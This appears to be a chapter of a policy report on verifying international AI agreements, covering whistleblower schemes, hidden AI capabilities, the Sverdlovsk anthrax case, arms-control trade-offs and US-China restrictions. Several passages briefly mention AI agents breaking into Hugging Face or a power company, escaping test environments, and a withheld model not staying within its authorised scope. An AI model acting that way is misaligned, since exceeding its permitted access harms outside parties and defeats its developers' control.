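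Loyalty is the more serious difficulty. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim discuss how the idea would look from Egypt, India and Malaysia. Rajagopalan points out that many people in developing countries regard arms control as a tool of Western domination, so they may see an informant as a traitor. Rotblat hoped that a wider loyalty to mankind would develop alongside patriotism. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim suggests a more practical motive. After a Malaysian engineering firm was investigated for its alleged role in Libya's nuclear programme, Malaysia introduced heavy penalties for illegal exports, which gave professionals in such firms their own reasons to speak up. Similar penalties might encourage people who work for suppliers of chips or cooling equipment to do the same, but they are unlikely to have that effect in an army laboratory.

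The weakest premise is that the law can protect informants. The government that breaks the treaty also runs the courts and the police. It could pass Rotblat's law, advertise it as Bohn wanted, and still arrest an informant on a pretext such as tax evasion. WMD Junction notes that most states have failed to pass or enforce even basic laws protecting people who report wrongdoing by companies. The problem is not limited to dictatorships. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at an Israeli nuclear site, told a British newspaper about his country's weapons programme in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. His case supports Rotblat's belief that some insiders will talk, but it also shows other insiders how they could be punished if they do.

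Rotblat considered the hardest case, Iraq under Saddam Hussein. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, he argued, other states would treat the refusal as a sign of nuclear ambitions and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept international offices on its territory, where citizens could make reports. He explained how to get Iraq into the treaty, but not why an Iraqi physicist would dare to walk into an office that the secret police could watch.

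Deterrence then depends on whether rulers expect a report to arrive and others to believe it. Rotblat worried about hoaxes, which a cheating government might produce to discredit the system. Suppose that at least one alarming report arrives in 80% of years if a state is cheating and in 50% of years if it is complying. If observers initially saw a 10% chance of cheating, a report would raise their estimate to only about 15%. If careful screening cut the reporting rates to 60% and 5%, a report would raise the same initial estimate to 57%.

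Rotblat's main screening method was to ignore anonymous reports and check the good faith of everyone else who reported. This would stop many hoaxes, but it would also exclude the frightened insiders whom the scheme most needs, so in a closed state it can easily remove true reports along with false ones.

States have not tried Rotblat's plan. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to the Princeton report, its negotiators did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause" protecting citizens who report violations, even though no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks.

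Much of the later work called societal verification relies on outside experts instead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification*, for example, concentrates on satellite images, social media and large public datasets. Those methods put far fewer people in danger, but they lose insiders' knowledge, which was Rotblat's reason for proposing the scheme.

### Whistleblowers and interviews in AI proposals

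Several proposals for AI agreements also draw on insiders for information. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend asylum for whistleblowers, reporting channels that work under heavy state surveillance, and interviews with AI staff in neutral places. They estimate that states could set up these measures within a year. Many of the technical methods they discuss need years of research, so they expect whistleblowers and interviews to be critical if an agreement comes soon.

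Baker and colleagues work out who would be likely to know about each type of violation:

| Violation | People who might know |
|---|---|
| False statements about a declared AI project | Its researchers and engineers, the officials and executives who ordered the deception, and anyone who helped to fool the monitoring equipment |
| A secret project in a known data centre | The same groups, plus the staff who manage the computers |
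| A hidden data centre | The same groups, plus builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers, and purchasing and finance staff |

Monitoring equipment at declared sites would be most likely to miss a hidden data centre, which is also the violation that involves the widest range of people. Even a declared project has hundreds of insiders. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These numbers may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

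Baker and colleagues also address the problem of police watching the office. The agreement would require each state to regularly send many of its relevant employees to a building secured by the other side. All visits would last the same time, so the police outside could not tell who had something to report. Inside, an employee could compare the state's declarations with what she knew of her own work, and might expose a false figure without having realised before the visit that anything was wrong. The two governments would agree on the permitted questions in advance so that visits did not become interrogations about trade secrets.

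Another proposal is to reward whistleblowers, but only after someone else has confirmed the allegation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, provides a domestic precedent. It awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and a successful informant receives 10–30% of the resulting fines. But those informants had the government's support against a company, whereas under an AI treaty the government itself may be the offender.

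*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that such schemes can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in a free country, but not with armies or secret government projects. A state could keep the guilty team off the list of people who make the visits, staff that team with loyalists, or quietly threaten their families. A state that had done none of these things could not prove it, because a complete record of its dealings with every employee is impossible to produce and would reveal too many other secrets.

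Stronger protection for whistleblowers can also make governments less willing to sign. An engineer who receives asylum abroad takes everything she knows with her, including secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which each employee gives a single yes-or-no answer and only the total leaves the building. This would leak almost nothing, but it would miss a violation if the people who knew about it never entered the building. They therefore focus mainly on monitoring chips, which are easier to account for than people and can't be intimidated.

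Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a complete whistleblower programme might in principle verify an agreement by itself, though they have doubts about how well it would work against loyal accomplices. Harack and colleagues are more convincing about secret military projects, because the state chooses who works on them. But avoiding other kinds of monitoring can create new witnesses. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a government that put a data centre under the sea to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one.

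## Which security-relevant AI facts stay hidden, and how contact can mislead

Informal contact reveals some facts about a state's AI much better than others, and it is a poor source for several that a rival would most like to know. For example, a builder who helps put a data centre under the sea learns its location and rough size, but not what its chips will compute.

The table below gives rough judgements for a rival that has normal commercial and scientific ties with the country.

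| Fact | Who or what might reveal it | How precisely | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Chip sellers, company accounts, suppliers of power equipment | Perhaps within a factor of two, and worse if most of the chips are home-made | A few months |
| Use of a particular data centre | Cloud providers, visiting engineers, former staff | Whether a large training run is likely, but not its purpose | Weeks to years, if ever |
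| Training methods | Papers, published code, researchers who change jobs | Exact for what the developer publishes, thin for the rest | Months to more than a year |
| Unreleased models | Staff, published results, slips in technical reports | That a model exists and is good at something | Often only at release |
| Weights and their protection | Security staff, job advertisements, company policies | Vague | Possibly only after a theft becomes public |
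| Military uses | Contract notices, papers by military researchers, suppliers | Which system the army bought, but seldom how much it decides | Months to years |
| Safety incidents | Victims, the press, company reports | Good for damage outside the company, poor for anything inside it | Days to months |

It is hard for outsiders to judge how well a company protects its model weights, because every company claims to take security seriously. A detailed description of the locks, staff checks and network controls would be more convincing, but it would also help a thief. An agreement between two states to limit a dangerous model is worth much less if a third party can steal the model's weights.

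Evidence about military uses goes out of date quickly. A contract notice may show that an army bought software for controlling drones, but the army can change the settings for human approval in an afternoon.

Outsiders mostly hear about safety incidents that harm someone other than the developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, harmed a company outside OpenAI. If an agent escapes its test environment but stays inside the developer's network, nobody outside has a reason to complain, although the near miss could be just as informative about how well the developer controls its systems.

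### What developers choose to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at several American universities started in 2023, scores large AI developers on how much they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third edition, uses 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and chips, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted their own reports. For the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers collected the information themselves, partly with an AI agent, and checked the agent's findings by hand.

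The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives IBM 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. It also states that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to send in a report, compared with 74% the year before.

Scores fell partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them, but some companies also stopped publishing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model using 6 × 10²³ operations, but in 2025 it gave no such figure. Its overall score still rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so a company can score much higher on this measure while withholding the number an arms controller would ask for first.

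Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model itself, such as its size. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but still scored well below average, so a foreign government that can download a company's model may still know little about the company.

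Several indicators come close to what a rival would want to know. They cover how a company divides its compute between teams, what it does to prevent theft of its weights, and its five largest government contracts. But even a perfect score would not rule out an unannounced model.

A low score isn't a sign of cheating either, because companies also hide these facts from competitors. Suppose 95% of developers that broke an agreement would conceal their compute, and 90% of developers that kept it would do the same. Learning that a developer conceals its compute would then raise the odds of a breach by only about 6% (95/90 ≈ 1.06).

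### Models that developers keep back

In 2026 several American companies held back or restricted their strongest models for safety reasons, so their released models are a worse guide to what the companies have.

OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, as its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber-risk level in its own safety rules. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A Chinese agency that could test only the public version would partly be measuring how often the model refuses.

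OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In early October the company also published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by a model that outsiders could not use, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Readers learned that this model existed and could do advanced mathematics, but only because OpenAI wanted them to know. The manuscripts contain no evidence about how well it could attack a computer network.

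The gap between internal and released models probably matters more to a rival than anything else in the table. In a conflict, a state can use its best model even if that model isn't for sale. Its developers can also use the model to build the next one, and its intelligence services can use it to look for flaws in foreign networks. These two uses don't involve customers, so customers wouldn't notice them.

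Developers now hold some models back because they are dangerous, so the gap between finishing a model and releasing it is likely to be widest for the models that a rival has most reason to fear. A constant gap would do little harm, because a rival could test the latest release and allow for the delay. But a rival that assumed a gap of four months when the real one was ten would underestimate the other side's progress by six months.

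The rival could also overestimate a developer that releases nothing for a year. The developer may have a model it considers too dangerous to sell, but it may equally have had a failed training run or have too few chips to serve customers. Tests of released models set a lower limit on what the developer can do, and estimates of its total compute set a loose upper limit, but the range between them is wide. Officials who can't narrow that range may plan for the top of it and speed up their own programme, even if the other side is keeping to an agreement.

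### What other states can see of a computation

Governments learn about each other through spies, satellites, trade and friendships. But Harack and colleagues conclude in their Oxford-led report that a state can't reliably obtain detailed knowledge of another state's computations without its cooperation. It can learn the broad shape of the other's AI programme, such as its investment in chips and power. Intelligence operations and cyberattacks may also reveal important details, but they are unlikely to provide steady access to the details of everything a rival's data centres compute.

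Part of the difficulty is that chips can easily change tasks. An agent who copies the records of one training run learns only about that run, and by the following week the same chips may be working on something else, in a building that looks no different. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will learn to split large training runs between many small sites without losing much efficiency. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but if it holds, even a building's size will be a poor clue to what is happening inside.

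This finding is based on published research and conversations with specialists in several fields, not on a test of what intelligence agencies can do. An agency that could read a rival's computations would keep that secret. Still, an engineer visiting to repair a pump is unlikely to learn more about those computations than a spy would.

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious cooperative work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect the same five years to improve the prospects for verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

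### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Contact can leave a government believing something false, which can be worse than knowing that it lacks the information. This happened after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979.

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million with a military microbiology site called Compound 19. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and producing biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. If a weapons plant released the spores, the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty.

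*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) includes a CIA report from October 1979 with one émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths from an accident at a Soviet biological warfare institute. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt later put the number at about a thousand. Alerted by émigrés, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from spring 1979 and found possible signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. In March 1980 the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals, sold illegally by private sellers.

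The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical because most of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. His doubts grew when he heard from an American professor, fluent in Russian, who had been living in Sverdlovsk on a fellowship that April and had seen nothing extraordinary.

The professor was independent and had no reason to lie, but his seeing nothing was little evidence against an accident. Researchers later placed nearly all the victims in a strip of the city about four kilometres long, and a foreigner who lived and worked elsewhere could easily have missed what happened there.

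### What the Soviet doctors told Western scientists

In August 1986 Meselson went to Moscow and spent several days with four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak. Two of the physicians and a colleague came to the United States in April 1988 and spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, summarised their account. They had counted 96 cases. All 17 patients with skin anthrax survived, while 64 of the 79 with what the doctors called intestinal anthrax died. Investigators had found the bacteria in uninspected meat, including some from patients' refrigerators, and animals had been dying in at least eight places south of the city. One of the doctors showed colour autopsy photographs of intestines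 covered in bleeding sores.

Meselson found this plausible for reasons that any specialist could check. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, where a Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. A 1927 outbreak in Yaroslavl, probably caused by sausage, had killed 27 people. Symptoms alone could not show whether patients had eaten the bacteria or inhaled them, because the two illnesses look much alike.

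The timing also seemed to favour the meat explanation. People kept falling ill for about six weeks, but the little evidence then available suggested that inhaled anthrax causes symptoms within two to six days. To explain the later cases, American analysts had to suppose that the cloud of spores had also infected cattle, which people then ate. The analysts' agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson had helped to discredit. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation of the outbreak. He also thought the outbreak needed more investigation, and kept asking to visit the city.

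### The map and the wind

Meselson reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team returned in August 1993. They published the results in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Local officials said the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead to find out where each person had been before falling ill.

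They then mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the week of 2 April 1979. Sixty fell within a narrow strip that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five of the patients lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that week, starting on Monday 2 April.

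Weather records from the city's airport, which the team obtained from an archive in Colorado, showed that the wind blew along the strip from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. that Monday. In the rest of April it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. Preserved autopsy slides showed damage between the lungs that is typical of inhaled anthrax. Old experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing illness, which explained the late cases.

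Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April and drifted south, but they could not establish what the compound had been doing. They estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American specialists thought the release must have been pounds. Wampler and Blanton report that Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation, later described industrial production of anthrax at the site. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had already told President Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological warfare installation.

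### Evidence that a cheat can stage

Most of what the Soviet doctors said was true, and their account was wrong only about how people had caught the disease. Animals south of the city had died of anthrax, and the doctors' figure of 64 deaths was close to the number the American team later confirmed. The autopsy photographs were probably genuine too, since the toxin spreads through the body however the bacteria get in.

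Some of the doctors may have believed it. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four from the Moscow meeting, later co-authored the *Science* paper that refuted it. Yeltsin, who ran the region for the Communist Party in 1979, believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about the cause. A witness's sincerity is therefore not enough to show that the account is true.

Likelihood ratios help explain why the doctors' visit should have counted for so little and the map for so much. Suppose an observer first thought tainted meat and an escape of spores equally likely. All the probabilities below are invented.

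| Evidence | Chance if spores escaped | Chance if it was meat | Likelihood ratio | Estimate that spores escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The American professor notices nothing | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 49% |
| Doctors give a convincing account, and a cover-up would be hard to stage | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Doctors give a convincing account, and a cover-up would be easy to stage | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
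| Nearly all the patients turn out to have been downwind of the compound | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 99.8% |

The doctors were equally persuasive in the second and third rows. The rows differ in how easily a government with something to hide could have put on the same presentation. If a cheating state can stage evidence as easily as an honest state can show it, the evidence should not change an observer's beliefs.

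The map, by contrast, would have been hard to stage. Soviet officials would have had to invent dozens of home and work addresses that fitted a weather record they didn't control, and persuade the families to confirm them.

A state could easily stage several kinds of AI evidence. It could show foreign scientists a data centre used to answer customers' questions while training a banned model somewhere else. A developer could publish a modest model and keep a stronger one secret. Its engineers might sincerely tell colleagues at a conference that the company does no military work, because nobody had told them about the team that does. A foreign chip maker's delivery records are better evidence, because the buyer's government doesn't write them.

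Genuine evidence from the wrong place can mislead in the same way. Baker notes that an inspection system built around declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Inspectors could measure a declared site accurately and still learn nothing about a secret programme elsewhere.

### Too many voices

Staging evidence is harder in an open country, where journalists and opposition politicians can contradict the government. But Finel and Lord argue in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* that openness can make a crisis between states worse. So many people speak publicly that observers may miss the government's own signal, and a nervous rival may pick out the most hostile statements and mistake them for policy.

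In the autumn of 2026, an official in Beijing trying to judge American intentions on AI had many statements and actions to consider. Trump said he wasn't looking to open the subject up, Bessent talked of exchanging best practices for testing, the Commerce Department tightened access to chips, and a congressional committee attributed much of China's progress to copying. The hostile statements and actions would probably have appeared whether or not the American government meant to keep an agreement. They should therefore have changed the official's estimate of whether it would keep one very little, though they would have been easy to quote in an alarming memo.

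Finel and Lord's argument concerns crises, in which leaders may have only days to decide. But an analyst who follows compliance for years can learn which officials speak for the government and which companies exaggerate. Noise is therefore a smaller problem in routine monitoring than in a crisis, such as when an AI agent has just broken into a power company.

### Why many contacts are harder to fool

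The best reply to the Sverdlovsk case is that a false account becomes harder to maintain when many people can test it independently. Suppose each contact has a 20% chance of noticing something that doesn't fit. With ten independent contacts, the chance that at least one notices is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A cheating state has to prepare every person the foreigners might meet, which an honest state doesn't need to do, and everyone it prepares is another insider who could talk.

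However, the contacts have to be independent. If one ministry chooses and briefs all ten people, the chance of catching a slip may stay close to 20%. The many expert scientists who heard the Soviet doctors in 1988 could question only a few speakers, who all told the same story. In 1992 the visitors could question dozens of families, who had not coordinated their accounts.

Even the Soviet authorities could not keep the accident entirely secret. The émigré reports reached the West within about six months and correctly pointed to the military site, though some greatly exaggerated the death toll. By 1990, doctors from Sverdlovsk were questioning the meat story in the Russian press. But outside scientists could not enter the city until the Soviet Union had collapsed, thirteen years after the outbreak, and an AI agreement would need answers much sooner than that.

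The reply is most convincing for facts that many outsiders come across in their work, such as how many chips a country has bought or where it is building large data centres. It is much less convincing for an unreleased model that only a few dozen hand-picked people can use.

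## Why governments restrict contact with rivals

The transparency-security trade-off affects ordinary contact as well as inspections. An engineer who can tell that a data centre has too much cooling for its stated purpose also knows where the pumps are, which could help a rival attack it. A government can therefore have good reasons to restrict contact even if it is keeping all its promises.

### Enough for one side, safe for the other

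*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the clearest account of this problem, in the context of formal arms control. It argues that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because the inspections needed to prove compliance reveal too much. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should otherwise prefer to agree on the balance of power that a race would produce and save the money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely do, because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

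Their model has two states, here called the builder and the watcher. The builder could secretly try to acquire a new weapon. The watcher can respond with war or an arms race, or offer a deal. Each attempt costs the builder $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability $\tau$. The builder will keep a deal if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V).$$

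The left side is what the builder risks by cheating. $S$ is the value a deal saves by avoiding conflict, and so the largest reward the watcher could offer for compliance. The builder loses it if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon, or if it fails and the watcher notices. The right side is what the builder hopes to gain, a chance to move from $V$, its position if the deal collapses, to $W$, its position with the weapon. The factor $\delta$ is slightly below 1 because both states value the future a little less than the present.

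To illustrate the model with invented numbers, let $\delta$ be 0.9 and let the two states divide something worth 1 in each period, so permanent peace is worth 10. An arms race would leave the watcher with 5 and the builder with 3, wasting 2. The weapon would raise the builder's position to 9, and each attempt costs 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success. The deal then holds only if the watcher would detect at least 43% of failed attempts.

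If spies and satellites detect only 20%, the builder has to admit inspectors. If every extra 10 percentage points of detection also shifts 0.1 from the builder to the watcher in a conflict, inspections that detect 46% are enough, and no amount of inspection makes the deal unsafe. If the same 10 points shift 0.4, the watcher needs to detect 66%, because the builder is weaker without the weapon and wants it more. But above 43%, the deal can no longer give both states as much as they could get by breaking it, so no level of inspection makes a deal possible.

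Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several negotiations. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. France would have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help defend it if it had seen what the minister in charge of the navy called "the bareness of the cupboard". In the INF Treaty talks, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access.

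Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons. The same office protected him from assassins. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while it was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but it was poor evidence, because a ruler who feared a coup had as much reason to obstruct inspectors as one who was hiding weapons.

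Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because perhaps no proof would have satisfied a government that wanted Saddam gone. They also point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases are, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

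### How AI compares with other technologies

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much else an inspector would see.

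| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since 1970: the technology put few obstacles in the way of agreements | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or tightly limited inspections |
| Hard to tell | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

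Nuclear fuel shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and only an inspector can tell which. But inspectors there learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments have been willing to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". The one agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections to settle what happened in Sverdlovsk.

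They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too. Software that guides a weapon can look much like software that guides a delivery drone, and both armies and companies are putting AI into almost everything. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they tested. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI and arms control, Daley (2026) is a little more hopeful about large training clusters, which are fairly easy to find because they need chips, power and cooling. But one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the army, so anyone who examines it closely could learn about all three.

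AI's position on the first scale depends on what an agreement limits. A ban on military AI would require telling military from civilian software, whereas a limit on all training runs above a certain size would not. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian cars and lorries. A limit on all large training runs would likewise place a heavy burden on commercial developers, and it would not make a shared cluster any less revealing.

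Domestic politics matters as well as technology. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

### Ties that nobody designed

The argument applies only partly to informal ties. In the model, a state monitoring its rival without inspectors relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Suppliers, customers and visiting researchers add to what it can detect. If they raised detection from 20% to 45% in the example above, the two states could reach a deal without inspections. Something similar happened with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which limited large warships without providing for inspectors. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship "from one source or another" before long, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to press reports as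 well as spies.

Cutting ordinary ties with a rival can make a formal agreement harder to reach. A state that learns less about its rival through ordinary contact needs more inspections, which the rival may consider too dangerous to allow.

But informal ties are also harder to make safe. The INF negotiators could choose a sensor that identified a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. A visiting engineer who can spot excess cooling can also notice other things. A government can admit her, refuse her or escort her, but it can't ensure that she learns only what would reassure her own side.

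States tolerate informal ties more readily than inspectors for two reasons. First, trade and joint research bring benefits of their own, so a government may accept leaks from a factory visit that it would never accept from an inspection. Second, most of what visitors notice never reaches an intelligence agency. This makes informal evidence unreliable as proof of compliance, but it has also reduced the danger of revealing information to visitors.

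### When harmless data stops being harmless

Better analysis weakens that protection. Suppose a laboratory advertises for engineers to work nights, a supplier announces a delivery of pumps, and a grid operator publishes figures showing a jump in local demand. None of these is secret, but a program that reads millions of such items could combine them to estimate when a large training run began. Learning sensitive facts from information disclosed for another purpose is called collateral inference.

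Daley describes how it could feed on itself:

1. Improved software extracts more from the same records.
2. The state that supplies the records fears spying and releases less.
3. Its rival becomes less certain that it is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this doubt to demand more access.
5. The demand makes the first state more afraid of spying.

Daley is writing about compliance records, but he says that other data, such as hiring, publications and supply-chain movements, would make those records revealing. He adds that a rival can store data now and analyse it later with better software. A government deciding what to release would have to guess what a rival could learn from it with the software available in ten years.

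The fourth step has a precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept and, as Daley points out, neither came from an instrument. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

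Daley's essay gives reasons for each link in the loop but doesn't measure how strong the links are. Better software also extracts more from the data that remain, so doubt grows only if states cut their releases faster than analysis improves. His main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring systems to separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they recorded. He accepts that this can't limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, such as job advertisements and research papers. A government worried about those can only discourage people from publishing them.

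### What China restricts

China's best-known limit on AI researchers' travel is informal advice rather than a published ban. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, because they feared the travellers might reveal confidential information. When a Chinese speaker misses a conference, the organisers may not know whether she followed official advice, couldn't get a visa or had a deadline.

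China's limits on consultancies affect the people who compile scattered knowledge into reports. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks on companies, and detained five Chinese employees. In April police questioned staff at the consultancy Bain in Shanghai, and in May state television showed a raid on Capvision, which arranges paid calls between investors and industry experts. An amended counter-espionage law took effect that July. It covers documents and data related to national security even if they are not state secrets, but does not make clear what counts as related to national security. An engineer at a chip factory who used to take expert calls therefore cannot be sure whether describing a production problem is now a crime.

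China has tightened some rules on data and loosened others. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations to give foreign courts or police, without permission, any data stored in China. In April 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut many foreign subscribers off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. In March 2024 regulators relaxed the rules on sending data abroad. They exempted data from trade and academic cooperation unless it included personal information or "important data", a category the authorities define.

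### What the United States restricts

American visa policy toward Chinese students has changed direction several times. A May 2020 proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and President Biden kept it. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Two weeks later President Trump said Chinese students were welcome. Students considering a five-year program in the United States have to take into account that the policy may change before they finish.

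Restrictions can also affect research meetings and journals. In May 2019, after the US government restricted trade with Huawei, the engineering society IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban within about a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The organisers of the 2025 NeurIPS conference added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas.

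Treasury rules in force since January 2025 ban Americans from funding Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Americans must also report investments in developers of many smaller models, down to 10²³ operations. DeepSeek's V3, at roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴, would fall within the reporting range. Congress wrote broader investment limits into law in December 2025. To follow the Treasury rules, an American investor has to ask a Chinese developer how much compute it used, which no agreement entitles an American official to do. Investors have no reason to ask developers above the ban's threshold, so this source of information is lost for the developers most relevant to an AI agreement.

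The most important recent restriction concerns rented chips. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau released a rule on remote access on 15 November 2026 (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power.

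The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's licence threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right because newer chips are faster. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 similar chips could repeat that model's main training run in about five months, so a developer could train a model of that size without a licence.

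Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, so the terms may change. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said that China would take "necessary measures".

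The legal basis of the rule may be open to challenge. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026.

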